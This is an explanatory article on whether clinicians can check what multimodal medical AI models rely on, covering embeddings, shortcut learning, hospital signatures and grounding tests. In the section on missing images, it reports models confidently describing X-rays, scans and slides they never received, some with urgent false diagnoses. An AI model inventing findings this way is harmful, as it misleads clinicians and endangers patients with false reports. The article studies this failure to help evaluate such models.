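# Can doctors check what multimodal clinical AI models have learned?

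## What is a multimodal clinical model, and why can a doctor not read what it has learned?

A multimodal clinical model is an AI model that takes two or more kinds of patient data, such as an image and text, and produces a medical output like a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a draft report. Many recent ones are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A vision-language model takes both images and text and answers in text. Doctors can see the model's inputs and outputs, but in between, the model represents the patient only as long lists of numbers. It is an open question how far anyone can find out which facts about the patient led to the output.

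Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied one such model in routine use at a 12-hospital health system in Illinois. When a radiographer finishes an X-ray, a server collects the images, the latest earlier X-ray of the same body part and a few lines of text from the patient's record. Within seconds, a draft report appears in the radiologist's dictation software. The radiologist edits and signs it, and must attest to having interpreted the images independently. Documentation time averaged 159.8 seconds over 11,980 readings, compared with 189.2 seconds before the model was introduced. Colleagues who reviewed a sample of reports blind found no difference in accuracy.

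The drafts were sometimes wrong. The team also ran the model silently as an alarm for pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. It missed nine of the 33 cases that met the alarm's criteria and had led radiologists to alert the clinical team. Most of the nine were small or uncertain. A radiologist can see from the film that such a draft is wrong, but nothing in the draft shows why the model made the mistake.

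*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* is a prospective study in which some junior radiologists started their reports from drafts by a model named Janus-Pro-CXR. Their reports had a mean quality score of 4.36, against 4.12 for colleagues who worked without the model. Gains in speed look less certain. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* timed three radiologists using a model named RaDialog. One spent 27% less time writing, another was slower on average, and the overall saving of 7.8% was not statistically significant.

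### Embeddings

A model computes with numbers, so its first part, the encoder, converts each input, such as the phrase "short of breath" or an image of a shadow at the base of a lung, into a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. This list is called an embedding. Each number is a coordinate, so an embedding is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Training moves these points until their positions are useful for the task.

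Text goes in as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token gets its own list of numbers. The image encoder in the Illinois model cuts a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image into 4,096 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each with its own list. The encoder then mixes information between patches over successive layers, so the final list for a patch at the lung base also reflects the heart, the tubes and the edge of the film.

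In their supplement, Huang and colleagues describe four fields in that model's text input: the procedure, the reason for the examination, the comparison film, and the names of the radiologists who interpreted the study. A radiologist's name is not a fact about the patient, but it evidently helps predict how a report will look, since in live use the team fixed one standard name for chest films and another for all other films to keep the format uniform. The name might also help predict which diseases turn up, if some radiologists see sicker patients, but nobody could tell whether it does by looking at the numbers.

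A shared representation is a common space of embeddings into which a model maps different kinds of data. In *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*, Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues (2026) say this distinguishes vision-language modelling from software that merely connects an image module to a text module. Developers have three main ways of creating a shared representation, and they often combine them.

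### Three ways of joining the data

**Contrastive training.** An image encoder and a text encoder each produce one embedding per input. Training adjusts both encoders so that an X-ray lands close to its own report and far from the reports of other patients. The usual measure of closeness between an image embedding *u* and a text embedding *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

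The top line multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of the lists keeps the score between −1 and 1.

Training then takes a batch of matching pairs and scores every image against every text. In the form that CLIP, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, made standard, the loss for image *i* (the penalty that training tries to make small) is:

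loss = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

Here s(i, j) is the score of image *i* with text *j*, and τ is a small number that sets how strongly differences in score affect the result. The fraction is the right report's share of the total. With three reports and τ = 0.1, if the right report scores 0.8 and the others score 0.3 and 0.1, its share is 99% and the loss is about 0.01. If the right report scores 0.3 and a wrong one scores 0.8, the share falls below 1% and the loss rises to about 5. A second term does the same for matching each text to its image.

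Such a model can classify images without further training. A user supplies the names of the candidate diagnoses, the text encoder embeds them, and the model picks the diagnosis whose embedding is most similar to the image's. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested MedSigLIP, a medical image encoder from Google, this way on four collections of skin images. MedSigLIP correctly classified 55% of the images in one collection and 24 to 28% in the other three.

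The loss does not separate signs of disease from the circumstances in which an image was taken. If reports on bedside X-rays tend to mention tubes and lines, the general look of a bedside X-ray helps match the image to its report, and the model will learn to use it. Such a cue is a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease.

In one type of multimodal clinical model, a vision encoder turns the image into a series of embeddings, called image tokens, which a language model processes along with the words of the question. MedGemma 1.5 (Google Research and Google DeepMind, *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, 2026) works this way and handles X-rays, CT and MRI scans, pathology slides, skin photographs and laboratory reports. Google offers it as a base for developers and warns against clinical use without further tuning.

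MedGemma uses MedSigLIP as its image encoder, according to the earlier *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), so it builds the token method on top of the contrastive one. For version 1.5, the developers left the encoder unchanged and trained only the language model further. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) reports that the first version, whose architecture version 1.5 keeps, turns each image into 256 tokens and represents each token as 2,560 numbers. A single X-ray therefore reaches the language model as 655,360 numbers. A CT scan may take up to 85 slices, or 21,760 tokens, which comes to nearly 56 million numbers.

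The model also receives a slightly different picture from the one a radiologist sees. For CT, the developers map three ranges of tissue density to the red, green and blue channels of a colour image. When an imaging study has more than 85 slices, they keep an evenly spaced sample, so a lesion visible only on a dropped slice never reaches the model.

*A Generalist Learner for Multifaceted Medical Image Interpretation* (Zhou, Adithan and colleagues, 2024) describes MedVersa, a model from Harvard Medical School and partners. An adapter reduces the number of image tokens, rescales them and projects them into the "language space". The language model then either answers by itself or calls on a separate module, for instance to draw a box around an abnormality. The detection module receives an embedding, which is a list of numbers, rather than a sentence that a doctor could check. Zhou and colleagues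 concede that the interplay of components can obscure the reasoning behind a diagnosis.

The Illinois model is a variant in which extra layers, called cross-attention layers, let the text generator draw on the image as it produces each token of the report. The image embeddings are not placed in the same sequence as the words.

**Fusion of separate encoders.** For the many kinds of hospital data that are neither images nor text, developers commonly train one encoder per data type and combine the outputs near the end. *Multimodal Integration in Health Care* (Hao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reviews a typical design for classifying breast cancers into molecular subtypes. One network extracts features from pathology slides, another extracts them from genomic and other molecular data, and a fusion model predicts the subtype from both. The same design can also use heart tracings or readings from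 wearable sensors.

One of their examples, a glaucoma detector built on data from 96,020 participants in the UK Biobank, combines retinal scans with photographs of the back of the eye and clinical data. A set of decision trees makes the final prediction. Its area under the curve was 0.97, meaning that the model ranks the affected case higher in 97% of random pairs of one affected and one healthy case. Hao and colleagues say the design stays interpretable because its developers could rank the features by importance. But that depends on the features, since a doctor can make sense of "age" at the top of such a ranking but hardly of "coordinate 212 of the scan encoder".

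### Why the numbers do not read as findings

The number of coordinates is part of the problem, but the more basic problem is that training does not produce a list matching each coordinate to a medical finding. If coordinate 17 stood for pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) and coordinate 18 for a fracture, a doctor could look up the few that matter and ignore the rest.

In the contrastive method, applying the same rotation to all image and text embeddings preserves their lengths and angles, so every similarity score stays the same, and so does the loss. But each new coordinate is a mixture of many old ones. The loss therefore does not favour reserving a coordinate for effusion. Other parts of a network may favour some directions over others, but nothing makes those directions match the terms clinicians use. Medical data also contains far more properties worth recording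 than there are coordinates, so each coordinate has to contribute to many concepts, each of which is spread over many coordinates.

This example is invented and far smaller than any real model. Suppose that two coordinates respond to three facts about a patient as follows, and that the effects add together.

| Fact | Effect on coordinate 17 | Effect on coordinate 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion on the film | +1.4 | +0.5 |
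| Portable X-ray machine | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| The word "ICU" in the note | +0.6 | −0.6 |

Coordinate 17 rises with all three, as expected, because they often occur together in the training data. Patients in intensive care are often too ill to stand, so staff X-ray them in bed with a portable machine, and many of them have effusions. An outpatient with an effusion, standing for an ordinary film, gets 1.4 on coordinate 17. An intensive-care patient without an effusion gets 0.8 + 0.6, which is also 1.4. A doctor who sees 1.4 cannot tell which patient it belongs to.

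The model may still distinguish the two patients, depending on how later layers use the coordinates. On coordinate 203, the outpatient has 0.5 and the intensive-care patient has −1.4. If a later layer adds coordinates 17 and 203, the outpatient gets 1.9 and the intensive-care patient gets 0, because the machine and the note cancel out and only the effusion affects the score. If a later layer uses coordinate 17 alone, both patients get the same score, and the model may draft a report of fluid that the intensive-care patient does not have. The second model would be dangerous and the first sound, even though their embeddings are identical.

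So a doctor would need to know both what makes a coordinate go up and what the rest of the network does with it. In MedGemma's 4-billion-parameter version, the rest is a language model with 34 layers whose effects do not simply add up. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* reports that the bare encoder, choosing by similarity score, beat the complete MedGemma model on all four skin collections, by about 10 percentage points on average. This suggests that an embedding can contain useful information that does not reach the answer. Sparse autoencoders are a family of tools designed to undo the mixing by rewriting an embedding as a few active features.

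By contrast, a doctor can see exactly what went into a points-based risk score. CURB-65, which doctors use to judge the severity of pneumonia, gives one point each for new confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol/L, a respiratory rate of 30 or more, low blood pressure, and age 65 or over. A clear-headed patient of 72 with a urea of 9, normal blood pressure and a respiratory rate of 24 has two points. Any doctor can recompute that at the bedside and see that the points come from age and urea. If the doctor learns that the laboratory mixed up the blood samples, they know the urea point is in doubt. The score may still be a poor guide for a particular patient.

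That uncertainty remains with an embedding, so experts can disagree about what the models have learned. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues hold that foundation models go beyond pattern recognition and can genuinely associate, reason and plan. Muneer, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging*, treat it as unresolved whether the models reason or only imitate surface patterns. A high test score is compatible with either view, at least when the test cases contain the same accidental cues as the training data.

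### Faithful and plausible explanations

Since doctors cannot read the embedding, developers offer explanations of it, such as a coloured overlay on the image, a sentence of reasoning or a list of important features. An explanation is faithful if it describes what drove the output and plausible if the reader finds it convincing, and it can have either property without the other.

If the model used only coordinate 17 for the intensive-care patient without an effusion, it could draft "small left pleural effusion" and give as its reason that the angle between the diaphragm and the ribs looks blunted. That explanation would be plausible, because a blunted angle is the textbook sign, but unfaithful, because the portable machine and the word "ICU" produced the finding. A faithful explanation would name those two facts. Radiologists would want that explanation because they would recognize it as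 a bad reason for diagnosing fluid.

Clinical expertise is enough to judge whether an explanation is plausible, but to find out whether it is faithful to the model, someone has to test the model, for example by deleting "ICU" from the note and running the case again. Muneer and colleagues include such testing in a checklist for telling hype from reality in medical imaging. They count it as a sign of hype when developers present heat maps or hand-picked examples as explanations without testing them. They ask instead for tests of faithfulness and robustness, and for studies of whether the explanations affect clinicians' understanding, trust and ability to detect errors.

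## What would a doctor need to check?

A faithful explanation would tell a doctor what information the model used, but the doctor would still have to decide whether the model was right to use it. The doctor would need to check whether the model used this patient's data or would have given much the same answer for anyone with the same request form. They would also need to check whether the information it used was a sign of the disease, and whether that sign will mean the same thing in this hospital, with its own scanners and mix of patients.

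A model can pass one of these checks and fail the next. If it diagnoses fluid because the film came from a portable machine, it has used this patient's data, but not a sign of fluid. A model that reads the tissue may have learned to do so only on images from one make of equipment. Mammography models trained on a single manufacturer's images have lost accuracy on other manufacturers' machines, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for practising radiologists.

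A case-level check tests why the model gave a particular output for one patient, for instance by deleting the word "ICU" from the note and running the model again. A model-level check tests what the model relies on across many patients, such as by comparing its error rates on portable and standing films. Doctors need both, because a case-level check can show that the portable machine raised one patient's score, but it takes many cases to find out whether this happens regularly and how often it leads to a wrong diagnosis. A model that relies on the lungs in most patients may still have relied on the machine for the patient being treated.

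Pathologists seem to want facts about the model as a whole before they start using it. Cai, Winter and colleagues interviewed 21 of them for *Hello AI* (2019), a study of what medical staff need to know before working with an AI assistant. Besides the reasons behind particular predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the model's known strengths and limitations, its purpose, and its general tendencies of judgment. The radiology review concentrates on individual cases. It advises radiologists to ask whether the explanation makes sense, whether the model attended to the right region or to a label or artefact, and whether its confidence fits the difficulty of the case. A radiologist can ask these questions at the workstation, but answering the pathologists' questions requires someone to run the model on a test set.

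### How a shortcut gets into a model

Whether a model learns a shortcut depends on how closely the cue correlates with the label in the training data and how easy the cue is to detect compared with the disease.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran what has become the standard experiment on this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Their models were convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier, and took no text. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were taken with portable machines because the inpatients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department,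 and the labelling software also counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

With rates so far apart, the name of the hospital is a good predictor of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues ranked the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test films by hospital alone and got an area under the curve of 0.861. The overall rates explain this figure. If one film with pneumonia and one without are drawn at random, there is about a 73% chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, so the ranking is right. There is about a 25% chance that both come from the same hospital, and that tie counts as half. Adding 73% and half of 25% gives roughly 0.86.

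A network trained on films from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.815 in Indiana. On Mount Sinai's films alone it scored 0.805, compared with 0.802 for the network trained only at Mount Sinai. On NIH films it scored 0.733, compared with 0.750 for the network trained only there. Pooling the data therefore had almost no benefit for a doctor at either hospital. The high pooled score probably came from the network telling the two hospitals apart.

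To test that suspicion, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Area under the curve, both hospitals pooled | Area under the curve, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
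| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was a stronger clue to the diagnosis, the network scored higher on films from the hospitals it was trained on and tended to score lower on films from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap between the two columns was statistically significant in every unbalanced set and absent in the balanced one. The experiment shows that adding data from more hospitals can create the shortcut if their disease rates differ, even though it is a common remedy for a model that works in only one place.

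A network trained to identify the hospital was also correct for 99.95% of the NIH films and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films. One clue was a metal token that radiographers place in the corner to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. When the team divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suspect that the network also detected subtle differences in how hospitals acquire, process and compress their images.

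Training a model for a single hospital does not remove the risk either. Within Mount Sinai, a network identified with 100% accuracy whether a portable film was taken on the wards or in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency films with the colours inverted, so that air appeared white. The researchers noticed this only after reviewing the images by hand.

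A hospital signature is particularly hard for a doctor to catch. Every film a doctor at Mount Sinai reads carries the Mount Sinai signature, which may raise all the model's scores together, so comparing patients will not reveal it. Someone has to test the model on films from other hospitals to find it.

### COVID-19 and recorded race

The pandemic made shortcuts even more likely, because developers in a hurry often took their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and their normal X-rays from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* and concluded that they relied on confounding factors rather than on disease. The models appeared accurate but failed in new hospitals. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning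 Approaches*, which summarizes the finding, lists laterality markers, annotations and image borders among the cues.

A model's performance can drop even within the same hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports a COVID-19 model that had an area under the curve of 0.76 on films from the researchers' own institution, but 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution that ran to January 2022. The drop shows that a test result from one's own hospital may not last, but it does not prove that the model used a shortcut, since the disease, the patients and the treatments may all have changed.

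Race is a harder case, because nobody knows which features of the image reveal it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, the networks reached areas under the curve of 0.91 to 0.99. Obvious stand-ins such as body mass index and breast density did not account for the result, and the networks still worked on badly degraded images.

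Even if a network can recover race, a diagnostic model may not use it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), using six collections of chest X-rays as well as skin and eye images, and found that disease classifiers did use demographic shortcuts. Correcting for the shortcut could even out error rates between groups of patients at the original site, but this did not reliably carry over to new sites. The models that were fairest at new sites tended to be those whose embeddings held the least demographic information. A hospital that buys a model because it passed a fairness test elsewhere would therefore have to repeat the test.

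### Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

Foundation models train on far more data than these older networks, and the variety of that data alone might keep them from picking up features specific to each hospital. The best evidence on this comes from pathology, where laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 small image patches covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings. They counted how many of these showed the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre, and divided the first total by the second. A ratio above 1 means that cancer type matters more than origin. Only one model, Virchow2, got there, with 1.2. From the embeddings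 of another, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier could name the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with only 83%.

They also examined the errors of a classifier that identifies the cancer in a patch from the most similar patches. They used breast and colon tissue, which all five centres had supplied. If the centre had no effect, the patches that misled the classifier would come from the test patch's own centre one time in five. With Phikon-v2, the closest misleading patch came from the same centre more than 95% of the time.

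Later models still carry the signature. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) studied 20 of them on 20,400 patches from Camelyon, a dataset for separating tumour from normal tissue. The centre could be identified from the embeddings with a balanced accuracy (the average of the per-centre accuracies) of 0.91 to 1.00. Grisi and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which rewards a model for capturing whatever recurs in its images, because a laboratory's stain recurs as reliably as tissue structure.

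A model may store the hospital without relying on it. What matters more is which signal wins when tissue and hospital pull in different directions, and for each patch Grisi and colleagues measure this with a margin:

margin = (H − T) / (H + T)

*H* is a patch's average distance to the five nearest patches from the same hospital with the other kind of tissue. *T* is its average distance to the five nearest patches from another hospital with the same kind of tissue. If *T* is 0.3 and *H* is 0.2, the margin is −0.2, and the patch is closer to the other kind of tissue from its own hospital than to the same kind from another hospital.

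Thirteen of the 20 models had a positive margin for the typical patch. Virchow2 did best, but 12.9% of its patches had a margin of zero or below. For Hibou-L, the figure was 99.3%, yet its embeddings separated tumour from normal tissue with 97% accuracy, so a buyer who saw only the accuracy would not have known about the low margins. A general image model trained on ordinary photographs, included as a control, had a better typical margin than 11 of the pathology models.

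The margin also predicted later mistakes. Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the embeddings while making tissue type and hospital coincide more and more in the training data. Models with lower margins lost more accuracy. On three benchmarks, the rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 when the test patches came from familiar sources, and between 0.64 and 0.85 when they came from unfamiliar ones. Someone can run this check on a model before building any diagnostic tool on its embeddings. However, it works only for a confounder that somebody has already thought of and labelled, so it would miss an inverted colour scheme that nobody had noticed.

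Other studies are more encouraging. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve pathology foundation models on eleven realistic image disturbances. They were consistently more robust than older networks, though increasing model size beyond the middle of the range helped little. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance*, a controlled experiment on soft-tissue tumours, found that several foundation models still performed well when the stain and scanner changed, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) scored how tightly each model clusters slides by hospital and found large differences, from 0.686 for PLIP to 0.028, almost no clustering, for KEEP.

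These results are compatible with the worrying ones, because a model can be more robust than its predecessors and still encode which hospital an image came from. That information does little harm until someone trains a classifier on data in which hospital and diagnosis are correlated. Most of this work is on image encoders alone, but a multimodal model built on such an encoder starts from the same embeddings and adds clinical notes, which are also written differently from place to place.

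For many models, nobody has done the comparison between hospitals. Haj Qasem, Al Sariera and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis*, found that most brain-tumour studies used a single dataset or institution and that few reported a formal test on outside data. Their count is approximate, but it suggests that often no one knows whether a brain-tumour model will work in a doctor's own hospital.

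### When is a signal clinically meaningful?

People use "clinically meaningful" in at least three senses, so it is ambiguous to call a model sound because it relies on clinically meaningful signals rather than accidents of the data. A signal may agree with medical knowledge, meaning that a doctor would recognize it as evidence for the diagnosis. It may be stable, meaning that it predicts the disease equally well in different hospitals. Or it may have a causal link to the disease that does not run through anyone's decision about the patient. The signal can be a cause, as when age raises the risk of dying from pneumonia, or an effect, as when air around the lung produces a visible lung edge on the X-ray.

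Chest drains show how much these criteria can differ. A drain is a tube that lets the air out of a pneumothorax, and many of the NIH films labelled as pneumothorax show one. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the obvious tube instead of the air, which can be subtle.

Checking an explanation against medical knowledge would expose a model's reliance on chest drains only if the explanation is precise enough to distinguish the drain from the pneumothorax. Every radiologist associates the two, and an overlay that marked the side of the chest with the drain would often mark the side with the air, so it could easily pass at a glance. A radiologist who realized that the model was responding to the drain itself would reject it, since the drain is a treatment.

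The drain may well pass the stability check, because doctors in hospitals everywhere use drains to treat pneumothorax. Zech and colleagues note that a model that exploits common medical practice may generalize well and still have little clinical use. Similarly, DeGrave and colleagues conclude from their COVID-19 models that good results on outside data are not enough to show that a model relies on signs of disease.

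The drain fails the causal criterion. The pneumothorax led to the drain only because a doctor had already found the pneumothorax and decided to treat it. The model would be useful for a patient who arrives in the emergency department with an undiagnosed pneumothorax, but that patient has no drain, so the model might report no pneumothorax. A tester could expose the fault by scoring the model separately on X-rays taken before any drain was inserted.

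Judging models by whether they agree with medical knowledge would also throw out discoveries. De Jong and colleagues point out that some pathology models can detect microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA, from routinely stained slides. Pathologists struggle to see it under the microscope, and what the models pick up is not in the textbook, but it may still be real biology. A laboratory test of the tumour's DNA can confirm whether the predictions are right, but not whether they are right for a biological reason, because if one hospital sends in more unstable tumours than the others, its stain would predict instability too. In the cancer-type experiment, the models that were better at naming the cancer also tended to be better at naming the hospital, and de Jong and colleagues ask how much of the accuracy came from recognising the hospital. When doctors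 don't recognise a sign, they therefore have to rely on tests across hospitals, with the disease rates balanced as Zech and colleagues balanced them.

A familiar sign can also mislead. Suppose a model learned to predict lung cancer in a hospital where most patients with fluid around the lung came from the cancer ward. Fluid is a recognized sign of cancer, so a doctor who learned that the model had used it would probably be satisfied. But heart failure also causes fluid, and in a hospital with a large heart clinic the model would give far too many patients a high cancer score. Cancer does cause fluid, but the model gives that sign too much weight. An explanation of one patient's score would not reveal this. The doctor would need to know how often the model is right for patients with fluid in a population like their own.

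Agreement with medical knowledge is the only one of the three criteria that a doctor can apply unaided, and it is more useful for spotting untrustworthy outputs than for confirming trustworthy ones. A doctor has good reason to distrust an output if the explanation centres on a metal token or a drain. But even when it centres on a textbook sign, the doctor still can't tell whether the explanation is faithful, whether the model weighs the sign correctly, or whether it would do so for another hospital's patients.

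## Does the model use the image and the other patient data it is given?

The simplest way to find out whether a model uses an input is to change the input and see whether the answer changes. A tester can remove the X-ray, swap it for another patient's or cover part of it, and ask the same question again. If changing the X-ray doesn't change the answer for any of many patients, the model probably isn't using the X-rays. Anyone who can send questions to the model can run this test, because it doesn't require access to the embeddings.

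A high score on a set of test questions doesn't show that a model uses the image, since the question alone may be enough to guess the answer. If nine in ten patients whose doctors ask about fluid around the lung have it, a model can be right 90% of the time by always answering yes. Testers therefore use a text-only baseline, a model that answers the same questions without seeing the image. A model has to beat that baseline before its score counts as evidence of grounding, meaning that its answers depend on the relevant evidence in the input.

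### Questions about missing images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, took the images away altogether. The team, based at Stanford University, wrote 200 questions about pictures of all kinds, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with no picture attached. A careful assistant would reply that the picture was missing. On average, every model they tested instead described the absent picture, without any sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. (GPT-5, one of the models under test, also did the judging.)

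Multimodal models can describe medical images they were never given. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a structured report of clear lungs and no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro, asked to check a missing MRI scan for stroke, described a large one on the left side of the brain. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each with fitting anatomical detail. A routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence made such descriptions more frequent, and most models then described the missing image 90 to 100% of the time.

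Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with a prompt that falsely said an image was attached. The model invented diseases more often than normal results, and among the most common were heart attack and melanoma, which call for urgent action. If an image gets lost between two pieces of hospital software, the result could therefore be a confident false alarm instead of an error message. Models flagged missing images more often on the companies' chat websites than through their programming interfaces, but this difference disappeared when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

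The team also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The share ranged from 60 to 99% across individual benchmarks, with the medical ones towards the top of that range.

These percentages do not subtract the accuracy a model would get by guessing. On a yes-or-no benchmark, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them still keeps 50/80, or about 63%, of its accuracy. One of the six benchmarks, the radiology set VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions.

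Chance explains less of the score on MedXpertQA-MM, whose expert medical questions have five options each. GPT-5.1 got 44% right without images and 65.5% with them. Gemini 3 Pro got 38% and 77.8%, so the images roughly doubled its score. That gain of 39.8 points doesn't quite fit the paper's claim that, for every model and benchmark, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. The models clearly do use images, but readers can't tell how much from the final score alone.

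Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. The model has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while the largest models have hundreds of billions. On a held-out test set, it outscored every leading multimodal model and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

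The small model could not read images. It had learned patterns in the benchmark's questions and answer options from 100,000 examples, which the radiologists had not studied. The result therefore discredits the benchmark as a test of image reading, but it does not show that a text model could do a radiologist's job. The model also wrote explanations that described visual findings, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations, so such a description does not prove that a model used the image.

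Benchmark designers often screen out questions that need no image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This method seems to miss many such questions. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks compared when the prompt said the image was missing than when the image was left out without comment. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the model works in two different modes. They infer this from the scores, and the guessing prompt also asked for written reasons, so the prompts differed in more than whether they mentioned the missing image. Whatever the explanation, someone running a text-only baseline should withhold the image without mentioning it.

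They also propose a way to clean existing benchmarks. Each model being compared first answers all the questions without images. The testers delete every question that at least one model got right, then run the models with images on the remaining questions. About a quarter of the questions were left after this step.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
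|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% | 81.0%, 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 63.5%, 22.1% | 68.8%, 23.2% |

The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, so someone who used the original scores to choose between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for medical images might have picked the wrong one.

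The size of the drop is harder to interpret. If three models guessed independently and at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, and the method would delete all of those even though their text contains no clue to the answer. The remaining questions are also a biased sample, because they are only the ones the models got wrong when guessing from the text. A model that still relies on the text will do badly on them, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing on the microscopy questions. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

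### Covering the finding

Removing the whole image shows whether a model needs it, but not whether the model responds to the right part of it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this with black rectangles. They put 2,575 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to nine systems. For 452 of the questions, radiologists had drawn a box around the finding on the X-ray. Another 1,400 asked whether a finding was present on X-rays without boxes, and 723 asked whether a sentence from a report was accurate.

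The audit uses three measures. The *causal grounding rate* is the percentage of correct answers that change when a black rectangle covers the radiologists' box. *Irrelevant-mask stability* is the percentage of answers that stay the same when a rectangle of equal size covers a distant corner instead. The *unrelated-image answer rate* is the percentage of correct answers that stay the same when the tester replaces the film with one from another patient with the same label, such as an enlarged heart.

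Any black rectangle can throw a model off, so the grounding rate means little until one subtracts the changes that the corner rectangle causes:

premium = grounding rate − (100 − stability)

For Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model from Google, covering the finding changed 33.2% of the correct answers, while covering a corner changed 4.0%. The premium is therefore 29.2 percentage points.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Grounding rate (%) | Stability (%) | Same answer after swap (%) | Premium (points) | Group |
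|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 66.2 | 33.2 | 96.0 | 80.4 | 29.2 | Uses image |
| GPT-5 | 64.7 | 24.5 | 90.3 | 75.4 | 14.8 | Uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.9 | 17.5 | 90.1 | 78.7 | 7.6 | Uses image |
| RAD-DINO | 58.8 | 6.4 | 99.5 | 82.1 | 5.9 | Uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 55.3 | 33.5 | 94.4 | 76.5 | 27.9 | Uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 43.0 | 40.0 | 56.0 | 84.5 | −4.0 | Unstable |
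| MedGemma-27B-text | 60.1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | Ignores image |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 51.4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | Ignores image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 45.5 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | Ignores image |

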